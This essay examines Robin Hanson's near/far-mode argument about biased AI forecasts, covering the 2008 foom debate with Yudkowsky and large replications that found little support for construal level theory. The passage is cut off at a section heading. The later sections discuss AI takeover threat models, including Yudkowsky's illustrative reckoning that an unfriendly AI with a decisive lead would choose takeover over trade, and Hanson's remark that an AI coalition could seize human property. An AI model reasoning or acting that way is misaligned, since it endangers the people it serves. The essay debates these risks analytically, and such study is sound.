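# Robin Hanson on near and far thinking in forecasts about AI

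## The theory of distance and abstraction, and what Hanson made of it

Near mode and far mode are the economist Robin Hanson's names for two styles of thinking. Things close to us tend to evoke near mode, which is concrete, detailed and practical, while distant things tend to evoke far mode, which is abstract, simplified and idealistic. Hanson took the distinction from construal level theory in social psychology. Since November 2008 he has used it to argue that people go wrong in predictable ways when they picture the distant future, including a future with advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Psychologists have published hundreds of experiments on the theory. However, in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025) tested its basic claims on 11,775 people and found only limited evidence for it.

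### The debate on Overcoming Bias

In 2008, Hanson, of George Mason University, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky both wrote for Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors of judgement and how to avoid them. That November and December they argued at length about whether "foom" could happen, meaning that an AI would improve itself so fast that one project would overtake the rest of the world. In the version Haggstrom (2013) outlines, people build an AI that is better than they are at building AIs. It builds a smarter one, which builds a smarter one still, until within weeks or even hours a single AI can take over the world. Yudkowsky took the prospect seriously and Hanson thought it unlikely. Their posts make up most of the 730-page book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

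Hanson opened on 12 November with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the results to itself until it can undercut most industries at once. He asked what would convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of working. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team gave the first public showing of the computer mouse in 1968 and set out to build tools that would help it build better tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community. Yudkowsky answered that the important factor is how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own design, and that this explained why human brains, unlike Engelbart's team, took over the world.

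On 26 November, two weeks into the exchange, Hanson posted "Abstract/Distant Future Bias", a short piece about psychology prompted by a review article in the journal *Science*. It never mentions AI, but the book includes it as a chapter of the debate.

### One wedding, two pictures

A "construal" is a person's mental picture of a thing, and its level is how abstract that picture is. Calderon and colleagues explain the theory with a friend's wedding, which you picture less abstractly as it gets closer. A year ahead, you are likely to think of well-dressed people and the value of celebrating a couple's love. The day before, you think about what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony.

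Time is one of four kinds of psychological distance in the theory. A wedding on another continent is distant in space, a stranger's wedding is socially distant, and the wedding of two people who may never get engaged is distant in likelihood. Like a year's delay, each of these distances should make people picture the wedding in less detail and focus on its essentials.

The theory's founders, Yaacov Trope of New York University and Nira Liberman of Tel Aviv University, define a feature as essential, and so part of the high-level, abstract picture, if changing it would greatly change the meaning of the event (*Temporal Construal*, 2003). Changing the couple would make it a different wedding, but changing the hotel would not. For actions, the abstract picture contains the reason for doing something and the concrete picture contains the means. A scientist can describe the same afternoon as advancing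 science or as typing in the morning's data.

The article that Hanson read, Liberman and Trope's *The psychology of transcending the here and now* (2008), extends this to all four distances. It also claims that each kind of distance evokes the others, because all of them contribute to a single underlying sense of how removed a thing is from oneself. Someone who hears that an event is far away in space should then also tend to place it later in time and think it less likely. The article further claims that abstract thinking makes things seem distant, just as distance makes people think abstractly. A person who has been thinking about why people marry should therefore place a wedding further off than one who has been thinking about how to get there.

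Trope and Liberman suggest that thinking abstractly about distant events begins as a sensible habit. Details of a future event usually become available only as it approaches, and people can often put off deciding until then, so general knowledge is enough for a long time. Ohio State University's *A Brief Introduction to Construal Level Theory* gives the example of a beach holiday next year: you don't know which beach you'll visit or how warm it will be, but you can expect sand and sun at nearly any beach, and that is enough to decide whether you want to go. Trope and Liberman propose that the habit continues even without these reasons for it, when people know exactly as much about distant events as about near ones and the decision is final in both cases.

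According to the same article, people may be at least as confident in distant forecasts as in near ones, even though they normally know less about the distant future and their forecasts of it should be less accurate. This is because an abstract picture leaves out the incidental details that make a forecaster hesitate. When Hanson charges that people are too sure of themselves about the distant future, he repeats an idea the psychologists had proposed five years earlier.

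### Hanson's two lists

In "Abstract/Distant Future Bias" Hanson condensed the *Science* review into two lists and wrote that the items in each bring one another to mind. Below the lists he quoted passages from the review. The table paraphrases his near and far features side by side, with the quotations relevant to each.

| Near | Far | Support that Hanson quotes from the review |
|---|---|---|
| Here, now, me, us | There, then, them | The hypothesis that the distances hang together |
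| Real, likely, local events that depart from the trend | Hypothetical, unlikely, global events that follow the trend | People predicting for a distant place relied more on the overall trend |
| Concrete, unstructured details that depend on context and have little to do with the goal | Abstract, coarse outlines that depend less on context and relate to the goal | People thinking of a more distant event sorted objects into fewer, broader groups |
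| Safe, feasible acts | Risky, desirable acts | A distant lecture's interest mattered more and its convenience less; people took longer odds on distant bets |
| Secondary, local concerns | Central, global, symbolic concerns | None |
| Socially close people with unstable traits | Socially distant people with stable traits | People described out-groups more abstractly, as having more stable traits |
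| No counterpart | Confident predictions | Students were surer that a more distant experiment would confirm the theory |
| No counterpart | Polarised evaluations | None |

Most of the far list therefore comes from Liberman and Trope, but Hanson stretched it in places. In the finding about trends, "global" means overall, as opposed to a local exception. In Hanson's post it comes to mean worldwide, and a few lines later he has people expecting a "global conflict". He also gives no quotation to support the "symbolic" concerns, although he goes on to say that people will take chances with the future for the sake of grand symbolic values. That may be a fair extrapolation from the finding that desirability counts for more at a distance, but it is Hanson's own and goes well beyond guest lectures and bets.

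Hanson also treated a difference of degree as something closer to a division. Liberman and Trope write about levels of construal, and the line about the brain that Hanson quotes at the start of his post describes a hierarchy in which higher points represent increasingly abstract aspects of things. By the following year, Hanson was writing about separate near and far systems in distinct brain regions. About four years after the first post, he described the distinction more loosely and allowed for "some intermediate mix" of the modes. LessWrong, the forum to which Yudkowsky later moved his essays, still reproduces the original lists word for word in its entry on *near far thinking*.

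### From bundled features to biased forecasts

Hanson's main addition was to argue that the features on each list mostly cannot go together in reality, so a mind that groups them must be biased about both the present and the distant future.

Some of the traits grouped together in the lists fit poorly. An event that follows a trend is ordinarily more likely than one that breaks it, yet the far list groups trend-following with unlikely, and the near list groups trend-breaking with likely. Confident predictions are on the same list as hypothetical events, about which confidence is hardest to justify. Other traits can occur together but don't have to. Next year's wedding, for example, may be a small local event, full of mishaps, among people you know well. Trope and Liberman accept this last point in their longer 2010 review, in a passage Hanson quotes in *Near-Far Summary*, where they say that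 an event from long ago need not have happened far away or to a stranger, and need not be improbable.

"Cannot go together" is therefore too strong, but the argument needs only that people associate the features more closely than they occur together in the world. Whether people do so is harder to settle than Hanson's "must" suggests, because some of the association is accurate. People far away usually are strangers, and a planner usually does know less about next year than about tomorrow. Someone picturing a distant wedding can reasonably leave out the hotel if nobody has booked one, but would be wrong to conclude that the day will go smoothly because the picture contains nothing that could go wrong. Hanson's inference is safest for errors of this kind, where a forecaster assumes that something is simple because their mental picture of it is.

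Hanson took the near list to describe a mind absorbed in itself and in the details before it, which sees much as uncertain and acts safely on the desires of the moment. He likened this to smoking weed. He took the far list to describe a forecaster who is overconfident, relies on trends and loose theories, neglects variation and practical obstacles, and expects the main events to happen far away and in much the same way across large regions. He thought such a forecaster would readily see history as heading towards conflict with a united and alien "them", and would overlook a future of trillions of quirky creatures, not so different from us, who mostly get along. He asked "Sound familiar?" during an argument about AI taking over the world.

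Hanson cautioned that being biased towards seeing things a certain way does not mean that they aren't that way. Such a bias is a reason to re-examine how one arrived at a belief, and perhaps to hold it less firmly, but it is not evidence about the future itself. The same caution applies to the picture he preferred, because people could be prone to overlook the trillions of contented creatures and still be right not to expect them.

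### Why far mode should be idealistic

So far the theory explains why distant thinking is simple. Hanson also holds that it is high-minded, but he disagrees with the psychologists about why. For Trope and Liberman, the value people put on an act depends on how they describe it to themselves. From a distance, handing a dollar to a homeless person in the subway late at night looks better because people think of it as "helping another person", and peeking at a neighbour's exam looks worse because they think of it as "cheating". Distant judgements are more principled because principles are general, and this explanation doesn't require any deception.

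Hanson's explanation involves deception. In *A Tale Of Two Tradeoffs* (2009), he starts by saying that a social creature's thoughts have two jobs: they guide its actions, and they affect what others think of it. Two minds would take more resources than one that compromises between the jobs, and others would have to believe that the mind making the good impression was in charge. A single mind must also choose how much detail to use. You can learn more by studying a photograph of a room, but a verbal description is quicker to take in and easier to compare with descriptions of other rooms. Detailed thinking takes more effort, so it makes sense to use it on what is close, since close things tend to matter more.

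Hanson then combines the two tradeoffs. Decisions about distant, hypothetical or improbable things have smaller consequences than decisions about near ones, but other people still judge us by our opinions on them. A simple rule for a social mind is therefore to use detailed thinking to make decisions and sparse thinking to make a good impression. A creature that cared only about deciding well would want its rough estimates to agree on average with its careful ones, but a social creature gains by letting them diverge, so long as it doesn't notice. Hanson added that he wanted to explain how hypocrisy is possible at all, given how hard it is to keep even one set of opinions coherent. His examples are people who value particular foreign-born associates but oppose immigration, and people who say they care about distant generations but save nothing for them.

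If this is right, opinions about the distant future are especially suspect, because holding them has few consequences and others can see them. But the argument is about how a mind would best be designed, and the post cites no experiment to support it. Evidence that Hanson cited later supports it only partly. In 2014 he reported three studies in which people who rated lists of goals came across as moral, while people who narrated their own lives came across as selfish. Those studies compared seeing oneself from outside with seeing oneself from within, and they are more direct evidence about the wish to look good than about distance.

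One reader also objected that dieters, another of Hanson's examples, know that their plans and behaviour conflict, and often talk about it. Under Hanson's later post, others doubted that near thinking is much good at decisions, since the far plan is sometimes the practical one. People get drunk the night before exams, but they arrange automatic savings and buy gym memberships when they are thinking from a distance.

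Hanson accepts that far thinking is useful. Trope and Liberman's longer review links the capacity for abstraction to toolmaking, language, farming and the growth of states, and in *Near-Far Summary* Hanson agrees that civilisation depends on it. But he complains that far minds are also "more deluded and hypocritical", and he ends by naming the species *homo hypocritus*. In *Homo Hypocritus* he offers another conjecture, that humans evolved large brains mainly to bend their group's rules without getting caught, for instance by staying just inside a vague norm or by arguing afterwards that no one had broken it.

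He also kept a list of cases that don't fit the idea that distance brings out people's ideals. In *Far Idealism Puzzles* he notes that people give more help to one particular person in need than to a large group, although the group is more abstract. Power is associated with far mode, yet poorer people are more generous than richer ones. People also care less about what is far off in time, likelihood or social connection. His answer, which he called inelegant, was that near and far are not the only influences on idealism. If so, the distance of a topic alone doesn't show that someone's view of it is idealised.

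## What the experiments show about distance and abstract thinking

Hanson's argument starts from the claim that distance makes people think more abstractly. Psychologists most often test this claim with a questionnaire called the Behavior Identification Form, which lists 25 everyday activities and offers two descriptions of each. For "locking a door", the choices are "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house". The second counts as more abstract because it describes why a person locks the door rather than how. A person's score is the number of abstract descriptions they choose.

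Liberman and Trope used 19 of these activities in the first experiment on the theory, published in 1998. They asked 32 people to imagine doing the activities either tomorrow or next year. Those thinking of next year chose more abstract descriptions, and the two groups' averages were 0.92 standard deviations apart (d = 0.92). At that effect size, a random person from the next-year group would have a more abstract score than a random person from the tomorrow group about 74% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The estimate is rough because the sample was small. The 95% confidence interval for d ran from 0.18 to 1.66, which corresponds to a range of 55% to 88%.

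Later experiments extended the result to other kinds of distance. In 2006 Fujita and colleagues asked 68 students in New York to imagine they had moved to an apartment just outside either New York or Los Angeles, and gave them 13 of the activities. The Los Angeles group chose more abstract descriptions (d = 0.55). Fujita's team also showed students a video and asked them to write about it. Students used more abstract language if they thought the video came from their university's campus in Florence rather than the one in Manhattan.

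### How a medium-sized effect shrank

*The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction* (Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues, 2015) is a meta-analysis that pools the results of 267 experiments from 106 papers. It found a reliable, medium-sized effect of distance on abstraction, and a similar effect on the evaluations, predictions and behaviour that the theory expects abstraction to change.

Averaging many studies doesn't help much if the studies that found no effect are missing. The typical experiment on distance and abstraction had only 70 participants. When 70 people are split into two equal groups, a difference has to reach about d = 0.48 to be statistically significant. If journals mostly publish significant results, the published effects will look medium-sized even when the true effect is tiny.

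In 2024 Maier and colleagues reanalysed the meta-analysis with a method that corrects for this bias. According to Calderon and colleagues, the corrected effect of distance on abstraction was close to zero. Maier's team also found far more positive results in the literature than such small studies should have produced. These findings are good evidence of bias but weaker evidence that the true effect is zero, because small changes in a correction's assumptions can change the estimate a lot. New experiments were a better way to test whether distance affects abstraction.

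Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood ran one of the more careful experiments, reported in *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?* Ledgerwood had worked on the 2015 meta-analysis, which the three now thought had probably overestimated the effect. They registered their analysis in advance and asked students at the University of California, Davis, to think about their lives one day or one year in the future. Each student had to enter the correct date, then spend a minute imagining that day or year. Among the 485 whose answers met the registered criteria, those thinking a year ahead chose an average of 13.88 abstract descriptions out of 25, and those thinking a day ahead chose 12.60. The difference is a d of 0.276, or about 58% in the terms used above.

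Sánchez and colleagues also listed the earlier studies from other laboratories that had used the questionnaire in this way. Most were small and supported the theory. The exception was an unpublished 2009 study by Bar-Anan, in which people thinking of the distant future chose fewer abstract descriptions. It had 897 participants, more than twice as many as all the other studies on the list combined.

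### The test in 78 laboratories

Calderon and colleagues collected their data between July 2023 and October 2024, in 78 laboratories across 27 countries and regions. Their 11,775 participants had an average age of 21.6. Each laboratory assigned people at random to one of four experiments, one for each kind of distance, and then to the near or the distant version. The experiments on time and space closely followed the originals of 1998 and 2006.

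The team had no suitable original study for the other two kinds of distance, so it adapted the same designs. In the social experiment, a 24-year-old British woman might imagine the activities being done by Hannah, who is 26 and shares several of her interests, or by Paul, who is 44 and shares none. In the likelihood experiment, people imagined helping a friend who would move house only if they got a certain job. A positive d in the table supports the theory.

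| Distance | Near and distant versions | Original d | New d | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow; next year | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.003 to 0.16 |
| Space | Home city; distant city in the same country | 0.55 | 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.11 |
| Social | Similar person; dissimilar person | No original | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.19 |
| Likelihood | 95% chance of the job; 5% chance | No original | 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.11 |

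Only time had a detectable effect in the predicted direction, and that effect was less than a tenth the size of the original. People thinking of next year chose an average of 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19, against 9.09 for those thinking of tomorrow. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one thinking of next year would score higher about 52% of the time. Five of the 19 activities clearly showed the difference, and another five clearly showed the opposite. A researcher would need about 4,900 participants for an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small, more than any of the earlier experiments had.

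If anything, the team's choice of original studies favoured the theory. They left out studies that other researchers had already failed to replicate and studies whose results had not fully supported the theory.

The social result was the opposite of what was predicted because the questionnaire's abstract descriptions also tend to be more flattering. For "resisting temptation", for example, people choose between "saying 'no'" and "showing moral courage". When Calderon and colleagues had other people compare the two descriptions of each activity, they rated the abstract ones as clearly more positive (d = 0.75). Participants evidently preferred the kinder description for someone like themselves, which made them look more abstract about Hannah than about Paul. Once the team controlled for pleasantness, the effect of social distance disappeared (d = 0.006). The same correction raised the effect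 of time slightly, to 0.12, and left the effects of space and likelihood at 0.03.

A second project, *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory*, presented in Budapest in June 2025, points the same way. It repeated 20 published studies of the theory, chosen at random, with 2.5 times as many participants, 6,513 in all. Nineteen of the 20 failed to replicate. The average effect was a correlation below 0.10, equivalent to a d of about 0.2. Samples of this size would often miss a small effect, so the audit doesn't rule one out. But because the selection was random, it is hard to argue that the researchers picked unusually weak studies.

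### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the theory responded in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a 2026 commentary in the journal that had published the 78-laboratory study. They argue that the project fell short of normal research standards. In their view, many participants weren't paying attention, some weren't native speakers of the language they were reading, and some translations lost the original meaning. They also call the methods for creating distance confusing, weak or mixed up with pleasantness. They found an effect of time when they reanalyzed some of the data and in a new study.

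The objection that participants were inattentive has some support, since 17% of them, and 21.5% in the time experiment, could not correctly answer a question about their instructions. But when Calderon and colleagues removed these people, the effect of time stayed at 0.08, although the confidence interval now just included zero. They also found no sign that results differed by country or language. If poor translations were hiding a large effect, it should have been clearer among participants who read the original English.

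The complaint about weak manipulations is harder to dismiss. The team checked that people found next year more distant than tomorrow, and the difference was large. However, so that the answers wouldn't depend on memory, each person rated the instructions on their own, from an experiment they had not taken part in. A person can agree that next year is far away and still not have it in mind when choosing how to describe locking a door. Sánchez and colleagues made their students picture the date for a full minute and found a larger effect. People who write about the distant future presumably also have a date in mind, so these students may be the better comparison for Hanson's purposes.

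The questionnaire is another weak point because, as Calderon and colleagues note, it captures only the difference between why and how, while the theory also describes abstract thinking as the use of broad categories and attention to causes. They chose it because, of the five measures they tried, it was the only one that worked as intended when they directly asked people to think abstractly or concretely. They also cite research from 2023 in which a modified version seemed to give larger and more reliable effects of time.

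Even so, the defenders' new results concern only distance in time, and the two sides already agree on the direction of that effect. The confidence intervals of the Davis and 78-laboratory studies overlap between about 0.10 and 0.16, so a small effect in that range would be compatible with both. If careful instructions do make the difference, the effect could be nearer the 0.28 found at Davis, which is still less than a third of the 1998 figure. An effect of either size would still not support the theory's claim that all four kinds of distance work alike.

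Another 2026 commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, also questions the study's design and measurements, but treats the results mainly as a reason to reconsider how psychologists test and revise theories. A useful revision would have to be fairly specific. Calderon and colleagues argue that such a broad and influential theory should include the conditions under which its effects reliably appear.

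### The findings that Hanson's argument needs

Hanson's warning about forecasts depends on distance making people more confident, more idealistic or more likely to overlook obstacles. Psychologists call these effects "downstream" because, in the theory, distance first changes how abstractly people think, and abstraction then changes their judgements. Calderon and colleagues tested only the first step. They ask how such small effects on abstraction could explain the large downstream effects in earlier studies, and they encourage other researchers to look for explanations that don't require the theory. Distance could affect confidence in some other way, so Hanson could be right about the bias even if he is wrong about its cause.

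*Predicting the Near and Distant Future* (Nussbaum, Liberman and Trope, 2006) provides the closest evidence for Hanson's claim about confidence. In the first of its four studies, people used a theory to predict the results of psychology experiments, and they were more confident when they expected the experiment to take place further in the future. In the other three, people predicted how well they would do on tests. For a more distant test, they ignored whether the questions would be multiple-choice or open-ended and relied on how much they thought they knew about the subject. This resembles the forecaster in Hanson's account, who trusts a general idea and overlooks a practical detail that could change the result.

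Nussbaum and colleagues conclude that people are more confident about the distant future when the outcome follows from abstract information, such as a theory or a general level of knowledge. This is narrower than the "confident predictions" on Hanson's far list, because it doesn't cover distant predictions of every kind. Hanson could reply that predictions about advanced AI usually rest on theories, and that these are the predictions he is worried about. But greater confidence is a mistake only if it exceeds the accuracy of the predictions. Someone who believes a theory could reasonably expect it to hold next year as well as tomorrow, but would need a further reason to be more confident about next year than about tomorrow. We would learn more about Hanson's argument from an independent repetition of this study with a large sample than from any further result from the questionnaire.

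Researchers have repeated some of the experiments on idealism. Eyal, Liberman and Trope reported in 2008 that people judged wrongdoing more harshly and good deeds more favourably when the acts were distant. Gong and Medin found the opposite in 2012. To settle the conflict, Žeželj and Jokić (2014), in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*, ran four studies with students in Belgrade. They used the original stories, including one about a family that eats its dead dog and another about a brother and sister who have sex once, with contraception.

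Distance in time made no reliable difference to how students judged the acts. On a scale from −5 (very wrong) to +5 (completely acceptable), their ratings averaged −2.32 when they imagined the acts happening next year and −2.44 when they imagined them the next day. Good deeds with a selfish side, such as a fashion company's gift to the poor that also raised its sales, did not seem more virtuous when set further in the future either. Social distance did have the predicted effect. Students who judged from another person's point of view were harsher than those who judged from their own, by a sizeable margin (about 0.6 standard deviations).

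In the last study, Žeželj and Jokić directly varied how abstractly students were thinking. Some students repeatedly answered why they should look after their health, which encourages abstract thinking, and others answered how they could do it. The theory predicts harsher moral judgements after "why" questions, but students were harsher after "how" questions. The same pattern held when the researchers combined their results with those of two other laboratories. If abstract thinking makes people more lenient, it can't explain why they are stricter from someone else's point of view. People may excuse in themselves what they would condemn in others, which fits Hanson's account of hypocrisy better than the psychologists' account of abstraction. But the distance that matters most for forecasts is time, and a year's delay did not make these students more principled.

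### From one year to several decades

The time experiments by Liberman and Trope, Sánchez, Calderon, and Žeželj and Jokić all compared roughly a day with a year. Forecasts about AI often concern events decades away. Soderberg and colleagues found that the size of the gap between the near and distant dates affected the results, so we can't infer from a weak effect at one year how strong it would be at thirty. Hanson could therefore argue that next year is too close to bring out far mode. That defence would be reasonable, but it would also weaken the original evidence for the theory, because the large effect found in 1998 came from the same one-year gap.

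The experiments also differ from AI forecasts in subject matter. Participants imagined activities such as painting a room or brushing their teeth, which they know how to do whatever the date, whereas nobody knows the details of a technology thirty years away. Trope and Liberman proposed that the habit of thinking abstractly about distant events persists even when people know the details. Experiments with familiar activities measure only whether it does, and over a year the habit appears to be weak.

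The experiments don't measure what happens when the details really are missing. Forecasters who lack details have to think abstractly, whether or not they have a habit of doing so. They could often assume that the future will be simple because their picture of it is, even if the questionnaire showed no effect. To test this, researchers could record how sure people are of forecasts for one, ten and thirty years ahead, and compare this with how often the forecasts come true.

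## How far mode is said to distort pictures of AI's future

Hanson thinks that people picturing the distant future fill in missing details with far-mode defaults. He described these defaults most fully in "The Future Seems Shiny", a post from October 2010 that Arjun Panickssery reprints in *Our Thinking*, an online selection of Hanson's writing. He starts by noting that faraway things tend to look blue, because blue light scatters more easily than red, and to show less detail. He suggests that this is why a search for "futuristic style" images turns up smooth, cool, blue scenes in the sky or in space.

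The post mentions robots only in passing, but it gives the reasoning behind Hanson's 2008 claim that people are primed to expect a "theory-predicted global conflict" with a united and alien enemy.

### From simple pictures to a robot war

According to Hanson, we sort distant things into few categories. We imagine future people with fewer kinds of food, furniture and houses than we have, and characters in films set in the future often dress alike. He says we also divide the future's inhabitants into a few groups, such as humans and robots, ignore the divisions within each group, and expect the groups to differ greatly. This habit would lead people to believe that "the AIs" will be a single group with interests opposed to ours.

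Films are weak evidence for this, since stories need conflict whatever century they are set in. People may also have better reasons for the belief. Thousands of copies of one AI model can run at once with the same training and faults, so the default could be roughly right about them even if it misleads people about AIs from rival companies.

Two groups can differ without fighting, so Hanson uses idealism to explain why we expect war between robots and humans. In far mode, he says, we think about values and forget mixed motives, so we picture future groups as sincere, consistent and good at acting together. Such groups could fight without compromise, because they would have no doubters or factions pressing for a settlement. "Of course robots will war with humans, we think," he writes. He adds that because we feel more righteous about the distant future, we more readily accept such a conflict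 then than we would today. This explanation assumes that distance in time makes people more idealistic, but a year's delay did not have that effect on the students in Belgrade.

Hanson also thinks far mode makes people trust theories too much. We treat theories about the far future as laws with rare exceptions, when we should treat them as tendencies that other factors can outweigh. He thinks we also reason by analogy, using broad words such as "progress" and "intelligence", and credit future inventions to flashes of genius more than to many people working through tedious details. For AI, these habits would favour the idea that one deep insight could produce intelligence and set off foom. In "Stuck In Throat", a post from 30 November 2008, Hanson doubted that a single measure of "smarts" could sum up most of what diverse AIs can do.

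He later applied the same idea to forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, he noted that people often say it is 40 or 50 years away. But when a survey asked when most people would lose their jobs, the answers were about twice as long. Hanson explained the difference with construal level theory, saying that when people are asked a general question about AI, they think of simple theories and overlook the obstacles. Someone may likewise be sure they will have a happy marriage one day, but unsure whether their current relationship will last through next week.

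Hanson thought it more reliable to ask researchers how far their own specialities had come in 20 years. He estimated that human-level AI was at least a century away. AI has since advanced much faster than that estimate implied. In 2023, he wrote in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* that large language models roughly passed the Turing test, in which a person tries to tell a machine from a human by talking to it. Focusing on obstacles can also mislead people if it makes them underrate a general method that overcomes many obstacles at once.

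Finally, Hanson says that people in far mode neglect feasibility, which leads them to make risky and overconfident plans against the enemy they imagine. Yudkowsky's hope in 2008 of building a "friendly" AI, one with known and carefully chosen goals, before anyone else built a powerful one is an obvious candidate for such a plan, but Hanson accepted its logic in "Stuck In Throat". He agreed that trying to be first was the only reasonable strategy if an AI could go from much stupider than humans to much smarter within a week, and nobody could contain it or stop others from building one. He found the speed hardest to believe, and findings about far mode can't settle that disagreement about technology.

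Yudkowsky also found a logical problem in the 2008 post. If a bias leads people to expect nine things together, it doesn't follow that all nine are false. If the nine were independent and each as likely as heads on a coin toss, there would be 512 equally likely outcomes. All nine things would happen in one, none in another, and only some in the other 510. Someone correcting for the bias should therefore expect a mixture, such as varied creatures that often fight or uniform ones that get along. Hanson's picture of trillions of quirky, peaceful, uncoordinated creatures is as extreme as the picture of war.

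Hanson replied that the bias doesn't stop after one step, because people keep adding compatible features to a scenario no matter how many it already has. He acknowledged that the psychologists had mentioned no data directly testing this. If he is right, the bias helps explain why people imagine the war in full, but it doesn't make the opposite picture any more likely.

### Why audiences prefer one strong idea

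Audiences may also introduce distortion. In "We Add Near, Average Far" (2012), Hanson discussed seven studies of how people put together and judge presentations. Presenters assumed that more was better and included everything favourable. Judges averaged the parts, so adding a mildly good item to a very good one lowered their rating of the whole. In one case, presenters paid extra to make a bundle of products look more expensive, but this made it look cheaper.

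The same could happen to arguments. If a speaker has one argument that a listener rates 9 out of 10 and adds three decent ones rated 5, the case has more support in total, but its average rating falls from 9 to 6. The researchers thought that presenters add because they consider each item separately, while judges average because they look at the whole. Hanson identified the presenters' approach with near mode and the judges' with far mode.

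He connected this to psychologist Philip Tetlock's comparison of two kinds of foreign policy expert. "Hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea, get more attention, but "foxes", who weigh many considerations, are more accurate. Hanson guessed that this contrast is strongest among futurists. He thought the best known would be those who "harp endlessly on one clear plausible idea", while the most accurate would probably be those who use hundreds of clues, many of them weak.

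This argument has an advantage over the others because it doesn't assume that distance changes how anyone thinks. If distracted audiences average the strength of a forecaster's arguments, they will reward forecasters with one strong idea on any subject. Readers will then hear mostly from those forecasters, even if they are all careful and honest. But an idea's popularity doesn't show that it is wrong. Hanson also saw that his advice was hard to follow, since anyone who studies part of the future in detail soon runs out of strong principles and has to rely on weak clues.

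### Total war or winner-take-all

On 29 November 2008, three days after he first wrote about far bias, Hanson used the idea to criticize Yudkowsky's picture of AI. They had been discussing brain emulations, or "ems", computer models of human brains that could do human work. Yudkowsky had imagined a state that developed em researchers one day before its rivals. If advanced nanotechnology already existed, the ems might run at a hundred thousand times human speed within an hour and a million times within two. Carl Shulman, a guest contributor, doubted that an American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave a firm with such technology in private hands.

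Hanson replied in "Total Tech Wars" that anyone can describe a new technology as a contest, because some people gain more from it than others. They can then describe the contest as a total war, in which each side believes the other will accept only total victory. He argued that such a war exists as soon as any substantial group believes in it, since others may then have to fight back. Careless talk about a winner-take-all technology could therefore help start the conflict the speakers fear.

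He also argued that people are too quick to see technology as war. He wrote that governments have wasted money on races to lead in some technology and that they overestimate the benefits of being first. He ended by quoting his own earlier sentence about the inevitable march towards conflict with a united enemy. The psychology adds little here, because fears can be self-fulfilling even if distance has no effect on thinking. A list of the failed projects, which Hanson didn't give, would have been better evidence than a theory about why people start them.

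Yudkowsky replied that framing matters only for some technologies. He distinguished three cases:

| How the technology develops | If competitors keep advances secret | If they share advances |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothly | Nobody dominates | Nobody dominates |
| Fairly steeply | One pulls ahead and dominates | Nobody dominates |
| In sudden leaps, or in ways that are hard to share | One can dominate | One can still dominate |

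Expectations can be self-fulfilling only in the middle case, where mistrust stops people from sharing. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology probably belonged there, but that AI belonged in the bottom row.

He then considered an unfriendly AI that has just gained a decisive lead. If sharing technology and trading are worth 10 units to it and taking over the universe is worth 1,000, it will choose to take over. The numbers are illustrative, but the choice depends heavily on the lead being decisive. If a failed takeover were worth nothing to the AI, it would do better on average by trying than by trading whenever its chance of success was above 1%. If failure were worth −1,000 units, that chance would have to be above 50.5%.

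Hanson agreed that an AI that saw itself in a total war would fight, but said that Yudkowsky hadn't defined "unfriendly". He also wanted a very strong argument that AI would be far more winner-take-all than any earlier technology, and he hadn't yet seen one.

The next day, in "Singletons Rule OK", Yudkowsky defined a "winner-take-all technology" more carefully, as one that tends to give somebody the option of becoming a "singleton". The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses that word for a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level. Whoever has the option might not use it, and a benevolent singleton might leave everyone free to live as they liked. An AI that cared only about making paperclips would use the option, unless an earlier treaty somehow bound it.

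Yudkowsky had also considered the uncoordinated future that Hanson accused people of neglecting and, rightly or wrongly, rejected it. He called a future without a singleton "obviously abhorrent", because independent powers would waste resources on defence and on racing to seize more, and nobody could stop a sadist from torturing captive minds. He drew on two of Hanson's papers about competition to settle space.

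Hanson answered that planning for your AI to take over the world, and saying so publicly, sounds like declaring total war. Yudkowsky objected that he cooperated with the world every time he shopped at a supermarket. Hanson's main concern was that, if new AIs can't easily take over, such announcements could needlessly cause serious conflict. That is a good reason to be careful about what one announces, but it has no bearing on whether an AI could take over.

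### Treating AIs as aliens in 2023

By 2023 the debate about AI takeover had spread beyond bloggers. Ten thousand people had signed a petition for a six-month pause in AI research, and Yudkowsky had called for an indefinite worldwide shutdown. In an essay for Quillette, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), Hanson opposed a pause. He argued that people "other" AIs, meaning that they mark them out as a group to treat with suspicion, exclusion, hostility or domination.

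This othering of AIs resembles the "alien united them" of 2008, but Hanson explains it differently. He blames prejudice against metal minds, fear of change, and ignorance of what future AIs will be like. He also says people use othering as a tactic when they expect a conflict, or a chance to dominate, and think they will do better by refusing to trade with the other side. The mistake he described in 2008 was imagining a united enemy, but in his 2023 account the people doing the othering are trying to unite, which they could do against their neighbours as easily as against robots in the distant future.

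Hanson comes closest to the near-far theory when he says that fears expand to fill the gap left by ignorance. He also complains that people want guarantees now, instead of waiting until they can picture the problems more concretely. Both remarks fit the theory but don't depend on it.

Most of his case is economic. Hanson expects many organisations to supply competing AIs, under pressure from the law and their customers to make the AIs behave. He compares the worst failures to military coups, or to managers who steal from a firm's owners. He accepts that a coalition of AIs could seize human property and that most people could die as a result. But any coalition with enough force could try something similar. Working adults, for example, could kill the retired and take their savings. He thinks they hold back mainly because they fear punishment and disapproval, and because one revolution could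 make it easier for others to turn on them later.

This is a better argument against seeing AIs as one side than anything in the 2008 post, because it gives reasons why they might not act together. But an AI that nobody could punish or overthrow would have no such reasons to hold back. Hanson's answer therefore depends on whether any AI could gain a decisive lead, as the 2008 debate did.

### Too little alarm as well as too much

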